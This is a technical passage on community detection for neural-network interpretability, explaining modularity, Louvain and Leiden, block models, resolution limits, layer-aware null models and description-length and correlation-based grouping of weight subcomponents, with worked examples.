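Once every pair of units has an affinity, the units and their links form a graph that community detection can search for groups. Fortunato (2009), in *Community detection in graphs*, describes a community as a cluster with many links inside it and comparatively few to other clusters. This description doesn't specify how many links are enough, and *Community detection in networks* (2016), a guide for practitioners, calls the task an "ill-defined problem". Each method therefore uses its own definition of a group. The most common one, the modularity score $Q$, tends to find the wrong groups when a large graph contains many small groups or when a group runs through many layers.

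### The modularity score

For a graph with $m$ links, divided into $k$ groups, the score is

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(s_i - t_i^2\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the share of all links that lie inside group $i$, and $t_i$ is the group's share of all link ends. If the group has $e_i$ internal links and its members' degrees add up to $d_i$, then $s_i = e_i/m$ and $t_i = d_i/2m$. In a weighted graph, total weights replace the counts. The squared term is the share of internal links expected under the null model, a random graph in which every unit keeps its degree but its links go to random partners. Each end of a random link lands in group $i$ with probability $t_i$, so both ends do with probability $t_i^2$. A single group containing the whole graph scores 0, and no grouping can score above 1.

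In the six-neuron network used earlier to explain the n-cut, the links have a total weight of 20. The links inside each of the two obvious groups have a total weight of 8, and the degrees of each group's neurons sum to 20, so $Q = 2\,(8/20 - (20/40)^2) = 0.3$.

Merging groups $i$ and $j$, with $e_{ij}$ links between them, changes the score by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{e_{ij}}{m} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m^2}$$

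This is positive when $e_{ij} > d_i d_j/2m$, that is, when the two groups have more links between them than the null model predicts. The formula does not depend on how the links are arranged inside each group.

### How Louvain and Leiden search

A graph of even modest size has far too many possible groupings to check them all. The Louvain algorithm improves one grouping step by step:

1. Put every unit in a group of its own.
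2. Visit the units in random order. For each one, calculate how much $Q$ would change if it joined each neighbouring group, and make the best move if it raises $Q$. Keep going round until no single move helps.
3. Collapse each group into one node. Add up the links between groups to get the new links, and keep each group's internal links as a loop from the node to itself.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller graph until $Q$ stops rising.

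The search determines the number of groups, so nobody has to choose it beforehand. But step 3 makes mistakes permanent. If the unit connecting two halves of a group moves to another group, the halves may have no link between them, yet after the collapse they can only move together.

The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement between steps 2 and 3. Within each group, it starts again from single units and merges them only where they are well connected to the rest of the group, choosing at random among merges that don't lower the score. It then collapses these smaller pieces instead of the whole groups, so a later round can still separate them. Leiden's guarantee that every group is connected is weak. *Axioms for Clustering Simple Unweighted Graphs* (Willson and Warnow, 2024) cites tests in which the Leiden software often returned groups that could be split by cutting a few links, including some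 groups with no loops.

Both algorithms normally work on undirected graphs, so a researcher who uses attributions has to combine the two directions or use a directed version of $Q$.

### Fitting a block model instead

A stochastic block model assumes that the graph arose from a process in which each unit belongs to a group and the chance of a link between two units depends on their groups. The degree-corrected version also gives each unit its own tendency to form links, so that a unit with very many links doesn't distort the groups. Fitting the model means finding the grouping that most plausibly produced the observed links.

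In the Bayesian form, this amounts to finding the shortest description of the graph:

$$\Sigma = -\log_2 P(\text{links} \mid \text{groups, parameters}) \;-\; \log_2 P(\text{groups, parameters})$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to list the links once the groups are known, and the second is the number needed to describe the groups. Adding a group always increases the second term, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the first term by more. In a purely random graph no division does so, and the best description puts every unit in one group. The search moves units between groups, as Louvain does, but it minimises $\Sigma$ instead of maximising $Q$.

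### Small mechanisms in large graphs

Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, constructed a graph whose groups are obvious and showed that the highest $Q$ belongs to a different grouping. The graph is a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to the next clique in the ring. A clique has 10 internal links, and 30 more links join the cliques, so $m = 330$. The total degree of a clique is 22, two for each internal link and one for each of its two outside links. Keeping the cliques apart gives

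$$Q_{\text{single}} = 30\left[\frac{10}{330} - \left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.876$$

If neighbouring cliques are merged in pairs, each of the 15 groups has 21 internal links and a total degree of 44:

$$Q_{\text{pairs}} = 15\left[\frac{21}{330} - \left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.888$$

An algorithm that maximises $Q$ perfectly will therefore return the wrong groups. A ring of $n$ such cliques has $m = 11n$ links, so the null model predicts $22 \times 22/(2 \times 11n) = 22/n$ links between two neighbours. They actually share one, so merging them raises $Q$ when $22/n$ is below 1, which happens with more than 22 cliques. Adding cliques elsewhere in the ring can thus cause two neighbours to be merged, even though the neighbours themselves haven't changed.

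In larger rings, groups of three or more neighbouring cliques can score higher than pairs. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) derives the general condition. For five-node cliques, groups of $\ell$ neighbours score higher than groups of $\ell - 1$ once the number of cliques, $n$, exceeds $11\,\ell(\ell-1)$, so triples overtake pairs above 66 cliques. In a ring of 30,000 units, which is 6,000 cliques, the best groups would contain about 23 cliques each, or 115 units.

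The same happens without a ring. In a graph of 30,000 units with 20 links each, or 300,000 links in all, a mechanism of five units has a total degree of 100. The null model predicts $100 \times 100/600{,}000$, or about 0.017, links between two such mechanisms. One stray link is 60 times that, so merging the two raises $Q$. A single link would be enough to cause this until each mechanism had about 39 units. The input-side mechanisms in the toy ReLU networks have only two or three subcomponents. Accidental links, like the interference weights that Turner, Wu and Batson found, are common in language models. A large group from Louvain may therefore be several unrelated small mechanisms merged together, and Fortunato and Barthélemy advise checking each group for smaller ones inside it.

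Groups with no links between them are never merged, and some weighted graphs also avoid the problem. Good and colleagues replaced the links between cliques with weak links between every pair of cliques, keeping the total weight the same. Merging two cliques then never raised $Q$, however large the graph, because the weight between them shrank along with the null model's prediction. This suggests that a full table of continuous affinities may be less prone to the problem than a graph that keeps only the strongest links and sets them all to 1.

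### Many near-best groupings

The grouping with the highest $Q$ may not be very informative, because many others score almost as well. Good and colleagues considered a graph with $k$ equal, sparsely connected groups. Merging two of them lowers $Q$ by at most $2/k^2$, or 0.005 when there are 20 groups. If the 20 groups form a chain, we can merge or separate each of the 19 pairs of neighbours, which gives $2^{19}$, or 524,288, groupings that keep every true group whole. More than a thousand of these merge neighbours at no more than three places, which lowers $Q$ by at most 0.03. The more groups a graph has, the more such alternatives there are and the less each one lowers $Q$.

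The researchers then checked whether the alternative groupings differ in their large groups or only in their small ones. They sampled groupings of a metabolic network with 482 nodes and 1,223 links, from *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. For each high-scoring grouping, they kept the nine largest groups and merged the rest into one. If the groupings disagreed only about small groups, this should have removed most of the disagreement. But the average distance between them fell by only 0.05 percent, compared with 13 percent in a random graph with the same degrees. So the groupings disagreed about the largest groups, which a researcher would probably look at and name first.

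### High scores in random graphs

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that graphs with no groups can have a $Q$ above 0.3 or 0.4. Fortunato and Barthélemy later mentioned that researchers usually take a $Q$ above that threshold as a clear sign of real groups. In a random graph of 200 nodes, where each pair is linked with a probability of 2 percent, the best division typically has seven groups with about 36 internal links each. Seven groups chosen without looking at the links would have about eight each. The best division's $Q$ is around 0.5.

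The high score comes from the search. Any particular division of a random graph is very unlikely to have so many internal links, but there are so many possible divisions that some of them do, and the algorithm finds one. Guimerà and colleagues give an approximate formula for a random graph with $S$ nodes and linking probability $p$:

$$Q \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{S}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pS}\right)^{2/3}$$

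$pS$ is roughly the average number of links per node, so sparse graphs are the most misleading. Pruning weak affinities before clustering makes the graph sparser, which raises the score that pure noise can reach.

$Q$ also rises with the size of the graph. Good and colleagues showed that the maximum $Q$ approaches 1 as similar groups are added, and they cite a web graph of 118 million nodes that scored at least 0.984. A higher $Q$ from a larger dictionary of features is therefore not evidence that the larger dictionary describes the network in a more modular way.

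Comparing $Q$ with its value in randomised graphs, much like the shuffle test, can show that the graph as a whole isn't random. It can't show that any individual group is real, so each group proposed as a mechanism needs its own evidence. For example, if a clique of six is added to a random graph of 200 nodes, it may raise $Q$ above its value in every randomised copy, while the other groups that the algorithm returns are still noise.

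### The dispute over modularity

Peixoto (2021) argues in *Modularity maximization considered harmful* that these failures have one source. $Q$ compares a grouping with a null model, which looks like a statistical test, but the comparison doesn't account for the algorithm having searched for the best grouping after seeing the graph, which Peixoto likens to data dredging. In his example of a random graph with 1,000 nodes and five links per node, maximising $Q$ produces 15 apparently clear communities. In a graph built from 30 real communities, it finds only 18 because of the resolution limit, while a block model recovers all 30. When he adds one larger community to a similar graph, maximising $Q$ merges the small communities and splits the large one.

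Peixoto also applied the method to 263 real networks and to randomised versions of each with the same degrees. The number of groups it found in a network correlated strongly with the number it found in the randomised version, which had no groups to find. He concludes that relying on modularity in a recent analysis is a "red flag", and recommends Bayesian block models. In a connected graph with $E$ links, maximising $Q$ can return at most $\sqrt{2E}$ groups. For the graph of 30,000 units and 300,000 links, the limit is about 775 groups, however many mechanisms the graph contains. For a block model with suitable assumptions, the limit grows almost in proportion to the number of units.

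*Equivalence between modularity optimization and maximum likelihood methods for community detection* (Newman, 2016) gives the best-known defence of modularity. It proves that maximising a generalised form of $Q$ is equivalent to fitting the planted partition model, a special case of the block model. On this view, modularity is itself a kind of inference. But the planted partition model requires all groups to have the same rate of internal links. The equivalence also assumes that the link rates are known, and it doesn't hold when groups differ in total degree. Mechanisms presumably vary a great deal in size, so the defence doesn't help much here.

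Others partly blame the search for the grouping with the highest $Q$. According to Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda (2022), in *Bayan Algorithm*, the usual fast methods rarely find that grouping or anything similar to it. Aref (2023) recommends approximate optimisation algorithms for anyone who uses modularity, "within its applicability limits". That advice is reasonable for small graphs, but on the ring of 30 cliques a better optimiser is more likely to return the wrong grouping.

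A broader objection is that no single definition of a group suits every network. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) calls the diversity of methods a strength, because different processes produce different networks. Good and colleagues expect some likelihood-based methods to have many near-best groupings too. Block models also assume that links arise independently once the groups are fixed, but affinities between units often don't. If A and B are active on nearly the same inputs, and B and C are too, then A and C must overlap. A block model may find groups that only reflect these forced triangles, so its protection against noise is probably weaker on a coactivation graph than on Peixoto's random graphs.

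Peixoto's argument is still more convincing for anyone looking for mechanisms, because a claim that a group is a mechanism would not hold if the graph turned out to be random. Someone who only wants to divide a graph into manageable pieces may not care whether the pieces arose by chance. Louvain and Leiden are useful for producing candidate mechanisms quickly, as long as the evidence for each one comes from elsewhere.

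### Why layers break the null model

The null model allows any unit to link to any other, but in a multilayer perceptron, links run only between adjacent layers. A group that spans many layers therefore counts as having too few internal links, even when it has every link the architecture allows.

For example, suppose a network consists of two separate mechanisms, each with seven layers of $w$ neurons, and every neuron is linked to all neurons of its own mechanism in the next layer. There are $12w^2$ links in total. Keeping each mechanism whole gives a $Q$ of 0.50, but cutting each one between its third and fourth layers gives 0.58. The cut raises $Q$ because the two parts of a mechanism have $w^2$ links between them, while the null model expects about $1.46w^2$. The expected number is higher because the null model includes links that the architecture forbids, such as those from the first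 layer to the seventh. In general, with $M$ equal mechanisms and $D$ sets of weights between layers, cutting the mechanisms in the middle raises $Q$ when $D$ exceeds about $2M$. Maximizing $Q$ is likely to split long mechanisms when there are few of them, and to merge small ones when there are many.

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) found this problem in networks whose structure they could see. They trained small networks by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, to move an agent through a grid to reach a goal, avoid obstacles or find the right key. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and a penalty on long connections encouraged separate modules to form. In drawings of the trained networks, distinct pathways ran from input to output, one for each axis of movement. Louvain cut these pathways into pieces, few of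 which spanned the full depth. It also grouped input neurons with many of the neurons they fed, forming dense groups that covered only one set of weights. By the calculation above, two equal, fully linked pathways with three sets of weights would stay whole, so the sparse and uneven wiring of the real networks presumably caused the splits.

Soligo and colleagues did not change the null model. They repaired the groups afterwards, in three steps:

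1. Leave out the input neurons, and run Louvain once on the weights and once on the correlations between activations, which can link neurons in any two layers. Then assign each input neuron to the group with which it has the strongest connections.
2. Score the weight-based grouping by adding its isolation, the average share of a group's link weight that stays inside it, to its adjusted Rand index with the correlation-based grouping.
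3. Merge whichever two adjacent groups raise this score most, and repeat until no merger raises it.

Merging groups raised isolation by 16.8 percent on average and agreement with the correlations by 33.7 percent, but these gains are weak evidence because the procedure maximises those two quantities. Interventions give better evidence. In one network, disabling a single group reduced up and down moves by 95 percent, as expected if the group controls vertical movement. However, merging can't separate units that Louvain wrongly put together. The networks were also trained to be modular, which reduced the average reward by 11 to 13 percent in the two obstacle tasks, and an ordinary network might not have such clear pathways.

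A more direct solution is to build the layers into the null model. For a unit $i$ in layer $a$ and a unit $j$ in layer $b$, the expected link weight becomes

$$P_{ij} = \frac{k_i^{(b)}\,k_j^{(a)}}{w_{ab}}$$

where $k_i^{(b)}$ is the total weight of $i$'s links to layer $b$, $k_j^{(a)}$ is the total weight of $j$'s links to layer $a$, and $w_{ab}$ is the total weight between the two layers. Where the architecture allows no links, the expected weight is zero. This corrects the seven-layer example:

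| Grouping | $Q$ with the standard null model | $Q$ with the layer-aware null model |
|---|---|---|
| Each mechanism kept whole | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each mechanism cut after its third layer | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The layer-aware version still has the other weaknesses of $Q$. An algorithm that maximises it will find groups even in random layered graphs and can merge small groups. The layer-aware version also needs a separate total for every pair of layers, and these totals are unreliable when there are few links between the two layers.

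Block models need a similar correction, because the missing links within a layer would otherwise count as evidence against a group that includes several units from that layer. A general block model can also describe a layered graph by giving each layer its own groups and recording which groups link strongly to groups in the next layer. This is accurate, but it leaves every mechanism as a chain of single-layer groups that someone still has to join.

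### Changing the resolution

The resolution limit has a simple remedy in principle. Multiplying the second term of $Q$ by a resolution parameter $\gamma$ makes large groups more costly:

$$Q_\gamma = \sum_{i}\left(s_i - \gamma\, t_i^2\right)$$

In the ring of 30 cliques, merging neighbouring cliques no longer increases modularity once $\gamma$ exceeds 30/22, or about 1.36. For 6,000 cliques, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 273. Calculating the right value requires already knowing the size of the groups, and one value may not suit them all, because a value high enough to separate the small groups can break up the large ones. Peixoto therefore considers the parameter generally ineffective.

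The Constant Potts Model, which the Leiden software can also optimise, removes the dependence on the size of the graph. Its score is

$$H = \sum_{c}\left[e_c - \gamma\binom{n_c}{2}\right]$$

where $e_c$ is the number of links in group $c$ and $n_c$ the number of units. Here $\gamma$ acts as a minimum density. Merging two neighbouring cliques in the ring adds one link and 25 pairs of units, so the cliques stay apart for any $\gamma$ between 0.04 and 1, however many there are. Willson and Warnow proposed seven conditions that a good clustering method should meet, including two related to the resolution limit. They proved that the Constant Potts Model meets all seven, and that modularity meets only one. Their proofs concern unweighted graphs and the best possible grouping, which the software may not find.

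A minimum density works poorly for mechanisms that run through many layers. A fully linked mechanism with 21 layers of equal width avoids being split through the middle only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.009, because most pairs of its units are in layers that can't be linked. The cliques in the ring need a value above 0.04. No single setting would work for both, so the score would have to count only the pairs that the architecture allows.

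### Consensus over many runs

Louvain visits the units in random order, so different runs can return different groups. Consensus methods use this variation by running the algorithm many times, recording how often each pair of units ends up in the same group, and then clustering the units by those frequencies. In the ring of 30 cliques, this could separate the cliques that a single run merges. There are two equally good ways to pair the cliques, so neighbouring cliques should share a group in about half of the runs, while members of the same clique share one every time.

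The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the table has an entry for every pair of units and every run adds another clustering. Agreement between runs shows only that the result is stable. If all runs merge the same two mechanisms, the consensus will merge them too, and even a random graph can have a best grouping that many runs find.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, combined runs in a similar way. They linked parts of Llama-family language models according to the skills those parts serve, which they inferred from pruning on different datasets. They ran Louvain at several resolutions and merged the results with average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two groups whose members are most similar on average. The communities had distinct mixtures of skills. But when they fine-tuned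 only the community associated with a skill, accuracy was not clearly better than when they fine-tuned a random set of parts of the same size, and fine-tuning all the parts worked best. Fine-tuning is an indirect test, because a model may learn a skill with parts that didn't previously serve it.

### Letting groups overlap

All the methods so far put each unit in exactly one group. That can't be right for the 50 output subcomponents of the toy ReLU network, which serve all 100 functions, and biologists face the same difficulty with proteins that belong to several complexes. One solution is to cluster the links instead of the units, so that a unit belongs to every group in which it has a link. Another is a block model with mixed membership. It gives unit $i$ a strength $\theta_{iz}$ in each group $z$, and the expected number of links between two units is

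$$\sum_z \theta_{iz}\,\theta_{jz}$$

Such a model has to estimate a number for every combination of unit and group, while an ordinary grouping needs only one label per unit. With 10,000 units and 1,000 groups, that is 10 million numbers instead of 10,000 labels. The extra numbers make it easier for the model to fit noise. Overlapping groups are also harder to test by ablation, since removing a shared unit damages every mechanism that uses it. For a first pass, it may be more practical to set aside the few units that link to nearly everything, group the rest, and then see which groups each of those units serves.

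### What groups inside single layers leave undone

Giving each layer its own graph avoids the difficulties with layers, but it cannot find mechanisms that cross them. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, took this approach with Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million single cells. He trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, which gave 82,525 features in use. Within each layer, he linked features by pointwise mutual information and ran Leiden with a resolution of 1, which produced 141 modules in total, between 6 and 12 per layer. The modules in the first layer corresponded to themes such as the cell cycle, immune signalling and metabolism.

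Each module has nearly 600 features on average, so it is more like a topic than a mechanism. The modules cover 96 to 99.5 percent of the features, but Leiden assigns every unit it receives to some group, so high coverage is not evidence of structure. Kendiukhov warns that shared membership "may be nearly unavoidable" with so few modules. Comparing $Q$ with its value for randomised graphs would be more informative. The first layer's graph has about 446,000 links, and the formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives a $Q$ of only about 0.05 for a random graph that dense.

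The atlas does measure links between features in three pairs of layers. Between 97.4 and 99.8 percent of features have at least one strong link to a feature in the other layer, with mutual information above 3, meaning that the two are active together more than eight times as often as expected by chance. One such link reflects a well-known biological connection. It runs from a feature for the regulation of mTORC1, a protein complex that controls cell growth, to a later feature for autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts. But nearly every feature passes this threshold, so passing it doesn't distinguish a feature much from the others, and the measure favours rare features. Kendiukhov counts these links without using them to form groups, so the atlas doesn't show which early modules continue into which later ones. Matching features by direction wouldn't show this either,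 because only 2 to 3 percent of features closely resemble one in the next layer.

A second round could group the 141 modules using the total affinity between modules in different layers. But it would keep every error from the first round, and it would miss any mechanism that has only one unit in each layer. The input-side mechanisms of the toy ReLU networks have this form, so clustering each matrix separately would find no correct groups larger than a single subcomponent.

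## Grouping weight subcomponents across layers

To find mechanisms like those in the toy ReLU networks, a method has to compare subcomponents from all the matrices at once. Two published procedures do this and link subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs, whatever layers they are in. Bushnaq and colleagues merge subcomponents into components as long as merging shortens a description of the parts the network uses. The other procedure applies spectral clustering to correlations.

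### A description for two readers

The description-length method begins by rounding. At each position in a sample of text, a causal importance above 0.01 becomes 1 and any other value becomes 0. A group counts as important at a position if at least one of its members does. A division into $k$ groups then has the cost

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ is important, $r_i$ is its rank (in practice, the number of subcomponents in it), and $\alpha$ is a setting that the researcher chooses.

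Bushnaq and colleagues justify the two terms by imagining two readers. The first wants to know which components the network used at every position in the dataset. This reader receives the full dictionary of components once, after which an index number of $\log_2 k$ bits identifies each component. The second wants to know about a single position and has no dictionary, so the description must include the matrices themselves. Large components shorten the first reader's description because it needs fewer index numbers, but they lengthen the second's because it must include every subcomponent in a component, even when the network needed only one. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much that extra length counts.

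The classical minimum description length principle has no setting like $\alpha$. *Clustering Words with the MDL Principle* explains that it selects the model with the smallest total code length for the model and the data given the model. Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the model's code length, which is the number of bits needed to send the dictionary once, because it becomes negligible for a large dataset. This does little harm, since every grouping contains the same subcomponents. But $\alpha$ can't be a literal number of bits. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix in their language model has 3,840 numbers, or 61,440 bits at 16 bits per number. With $\alpha$ that high, two subcomponents would merge only if the network almost never needed one without the other.

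The threshold of 0.01 is also questionable. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, the prediction loss was 2.94. Raising the cut-off to 0.1 increased the loss only to 2.95, so subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 contribute very little. But the clustering treats an importance of 0.02 the same as an importance of 1. This may be why Mayner recovered known mechanisms better with a threshold of 0.1.

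### What a merge saves

Merging groups $i$ and $j$ changes the cost by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = (s_\Sigma - s_i - s_j)\log_2\frac{k-1}{k} \;+\; s_{i\cup j}\log_2(k-1) - (s_i+s_j)\log_2 k \;+\; \alpha\left[s_{i\cup j}(r_i+r_j) - s_i r_i - s_j r_j\right]$$

where $s_\Sigma$ is the sum of all the $s_i$, and $s_{i\cup j}$ is the number of positions at which either group is important. The first term is negative because all the other groups get slightly shorter index numbers when there is one group fewer. The middle part is the saving from using one index number where there used to be two. The last part is the extra rank that the second reader has to receive.

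Instead of $s_{i\cup j}$, the paper prints the symbol it uses elsewhere for the number of positions at which *both* groups are important. This appears to be a slip, because a merged group is important whenever either part is, and only the "either" count reproduces the paper's rule for choosing $\alpha$. With the "both" count, every merge would shorten the description, and merging groups that are never important at the same position would shorten it most.

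Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so an index number takes 10 bits. Two of the groups are single subcomponents, each important on 100 inputs. If they share 90 of those inputs, at least one of them is important on 110. Before the merge, the description needs 200 index numbers, or 2,000 bits. Afterwards it needs 110, or 1,100 bits, which saves 900. The second reader received one rank-one piece 200 times before the merge, and now receives two pieces 110 times, or 220 in all. The merge therefore adds $20\alpha$ and is worthwhile if $\alpha$ is below 45. The table gives the same calculation for other overlaps, ignoring the small change in the length of the index numbers.

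| Shared inputs | Inputs on which either is important | Indexing saved | Rank cost added | Merge if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 bits | 0 | always |
| 90 | 110 | 900 bits | $20\alpha$ | $\alpha < 45$ |
| 50 | 150 | 500 bits | $100\alpha$ | $\alpha < 5$ |
| 10 | 190 | 100 bits | $180\alpha$ | $\alpha < 0.56$ |

Bushnaq and colleagues state the rule for two subcomponents that are important equally often. If $c$ is the probability that one is important when the other is, they should merge when

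$$\alpha < \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

The same approximation gives a simpler rule that also covers subcomponents with different frequencies. Two subcomponents merge when their Jaccard overlap, the number of inputs on which both are important divided by the number on which at least one is, exceeds $\alpha/(\alpha+\log_2 k)$. For $\alpha = 5$ and $k = 1{,}024$ groups, this threshold is one third. For single subcomponents, choosing $\alpha$ therefore amounts to choosing a Jaccard threshold. The overlap can easily fall below this threshold when a rare subcomponent occurs only alongside a common one. If one is important on 1,000 inputs and the other on 100 of those inputs, their overlap is 0.1, and with 1,024 groups they merge only if $\alpha$ is below about 1.1.

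### How α limits the size of a component

The rank penalty becomes harder to overcome as a component grows, because each extra input on which the component is important adds a penalty for every member. Take a component of $r$ subcomponents, all important on the same 100 inputs, and a further subcomponent that is important on 90 of those inputs and 10 others. Adding it still saves 900 bits but increases the rank penalty by $10(r+1)\alpha$, so it joins only if $\alpha$ is below $90/(r+1)$. With $\alpha = 10$, it would join a component of seven subcomponents but not one of nine, while with $\alpha = 1$ it would join a component of 88.

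At $\alpha = 0$, nothing prevents merging, and the shortest description has a single component that contains the entire network. At very high values, only subcomponents that are always important together merge. Between these extremes, the same network can be grouped into many small components or a few large ones depending on $\alpha$, and description length can't be used to decide which grouping is right because its definition includes $\alpha$.

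In the toy network with two MLPs, the choice of $\alpha$ hardly matters. The two input-side subcomponents for each function are important on the same inputs, so they merge at any $\alpha$, as do the 50 output-side subcomponents. If each input is active one percent of the time and the importances are exactly 0 or 1, the correct grouping of 101 components is stable for any $\alpha$ above roughly 0.6. Overlaps in a language model probably take every value from 0 to 1, in which case each change in $\alpha$ would move some subcomponents from one component to another. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and that their components may not be the best grouping. Repeating the procedure over a range of $\alpha$ values would show which components depend on the setting, and those that persist could be kept.

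### Random merging and the stopping rule

The search starts with every subcomponent in its own group. At each step, it ranks all pairs of groups by how much merging them would change the cost, then picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma J}$, where $J$ is the pair's rank, starting at 0 for the best. With the published setting, $\gamma = 0.2$, it picks the best pair 18 percent of the time and one of the best five 63 percent of the time. This randomness is meant to keep the search from settling on a poor grouping by always making the best immediate merge.

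Merging continues until only one component is left. The procedure then returns the groups from the step at which the change in cost crossed zero, where merging stopped shortening the description. The data and $\alpha$ thus determine the number of components.

Random choice can produce bad merges near the end of the search. When only five worthwhile merges remain, there is a 37 percent chance that the next merge will not be one of them. The procedure never splits a group, so it can't correct a bad merge later. A few errors among thousands of merges may not matter, but they are a reason to run the search several times and to distrust members that change components between runs.

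### Rare subcomponents and constant ones

The term for shorter index numbers, which the rule for $\alpha$ leaves out, can cause unwelcome merges between rare subcomponents. Suppose that the 1,024 groups in the example are important on an average of 100 inputs each. Any merge then saves about 144 bits because every other index number becomes slightly shorter. Merging two subcomponents that are important on 10 inputs each, and never on the same ones, adds only $20\alpha$, so they will merge if $\alpha$ is below 7.2. The pair that shares 50 of 100 inputs merges only below 6.4, even with the extra 144 bits. At $\alpha = 7$, merging would therefore lower the cost for the two parts that never work together, but not for the two that work together half the time.

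The same calculation applies to the 67-million-parameter model, where about 205 of nearly 10,000 subcomponents are important at each position. At $\alpha = 5$, any two subcomponents that are each important at fewer than about 3 positions in 1,000 could merge even if they are never important at the same position. The average subcomponent is important at about 20 positions in 1,000, but some are far rarer. The search makes the most valuable merges first, so merges between rare subcomponents that never overlap should come late. Users of the method should still check that the rare subcomponents grouped into a component are important on some of the same inputs.

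Subcomponents that are nearly always important cause the opposite problem, because they overlap regardless of their function. An attention layer weights positions by comparing a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones. In layer 1 of the model, one query subcomponent is important at 96.7 percent of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8 percent. They must share at least 96.5 percent of positions, so they would merge at any $\alpha$ up to about 366. These two do work together, since Bushnaq and colleagues found that they make several attention heads attend to recent word-pieces. But a key subcomponent in layer 3 is also important on almost every word-piece, and it would probably join them even if it had nothing to do with their computation. The resulting component would span layers only because its members are almost always important.

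### Compared with modularity

Modularity maximisation corrects for chance links, so it would group two of these constant subcomponents only if the link between them was unusually strong. The description-length cost has no such correction. Overlap lowers this cost by shortening the description, whether or not the overlap is due to chance.

Description length has an advantage over modularity in large networks, because the number of groups affects its Jaccard threshold only logarithmically. Going from 1,024 groups to about a million doubles the length of an index number, so the pair that shares 50 of 100 inputs would merge below $\alpha = 10$ instead of 5. Modularity's resolution limit depends far more strongly on the size of the graph. Whether two groups merge under description length still depends partly on the rest of the network, because shorter index numbers save more when the other groups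 are important more often. Adding a few constantly active subcomponents elsewhere therefore makes it easier for unrelated rare ones to merge.

The cost function also suits layered networks better than standard modularity does. It makes no assumption about which units can be linked, so it doesn't penalise a component with members in many layers for lacking links that the architecture forbids. It penalises the total number of members, which is a crude measure of complexity because four subcomponents that add their outputs together count the same as four that form a chain of steps. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a short description of the parameters in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, which is what they want.

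Neither objective measures whether the units in a group pass information to one another, and in their usual forms both assign each unit to exactly one group. Description length seems better for finding small mechanisms that span layers, if the user first sets aside the constant subcomponents and later checks the rare ones.

### Parts needed at different positions

The published method counts overlap only at the same position in the text, so it misses many of the links that attention creates. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an induction head, an attention mechanism that continues a repeated sequence by finding what came next when the sequence appeared earlier. Its query and key subcomponents may never be important at the same position.

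Their own case studies contain a similar problem. In "The princess lost her crown", one strong pathway to the prediction "her" begins at "princess", where the model uses subcomponents of both MLP matrices in layer 0 and of the value matrix in layer 3. (Value matrices determine what information attention carries to later positions.) The pathway continues at "lost", through a subcomponent of layer 3's attention output matrix. A second pathway, which detects that "lost" is a verb, uses two subcomponents of layer 2's MLP, also at "lost". On this sentence, the same-position count links the end of the first pathway to the second pathway but does not link the first pathway's beginning to its end.

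Linking two subcomponents whenever both are important anywhere in the same passage would recover the missing link, but it would also join subcomponents that only share a topic. Attribution may connect positions better, since it traces the information from "princess" to "lost".

### Spectral clustering on correlations

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaces the merging procedure with a graph. The strength of the link between two subcomponents is the Pearson correlation of their causal importances across inputs:

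$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (g_{t,i}-\bar g_i)(g_{t,j}-\bar g_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (g_{t,i}-\bar g_i)^2\;\sum_t (g_{t,j}-\bar g_j)^2}}$$

Here $g_{t,i}$ is the importance of subcomponent $i$ on input $t$, and $\bar g_i$ is its average. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups of strongly correlated subcomponents, whichever matrices they come from. Correlation requires no rounding threshold, and it corrects for how often each subcomponent is important.

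The correction changes little for rare subcomponents. If the two pairs from the earlier example come from a sample of 10,000 inputs and the importances are 0 or 1, the pairs that share 90 and 50 inputs have correlations of 0.90 and 0.49. The effect is much larger for constant subcomponents. The query and key subcomponents that work together in layer 1 have an overlap of at least 0.965, but with frequencies of 96.7 and 99.8 percent, the correlation of their rounded importances can't exceed about 0.24. Correlation avoids joining constant subcomponents by accident, but it also misses some that do work together.

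On synthetic models with known circuits, the method recovered the true structure, including the links across layers. This agrees with Mayner's results on toy networks. The same caution applies if each circuit had its own independent trigger.

In small language models, the method found clusters that span several layers. The text where they are most active suggests consistent linguistic functions, such as tracking important people or things in a passage, or handling the endings that mark tense. The paper offers these clusters as hypotheses for causal tests. The evidence supports no more than that, because clustering by correlation selects subcomponents that are important on the same text, so their top examples should look alike whether or not the subcomponents form one mechanism.

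### Is grouping needed at all?

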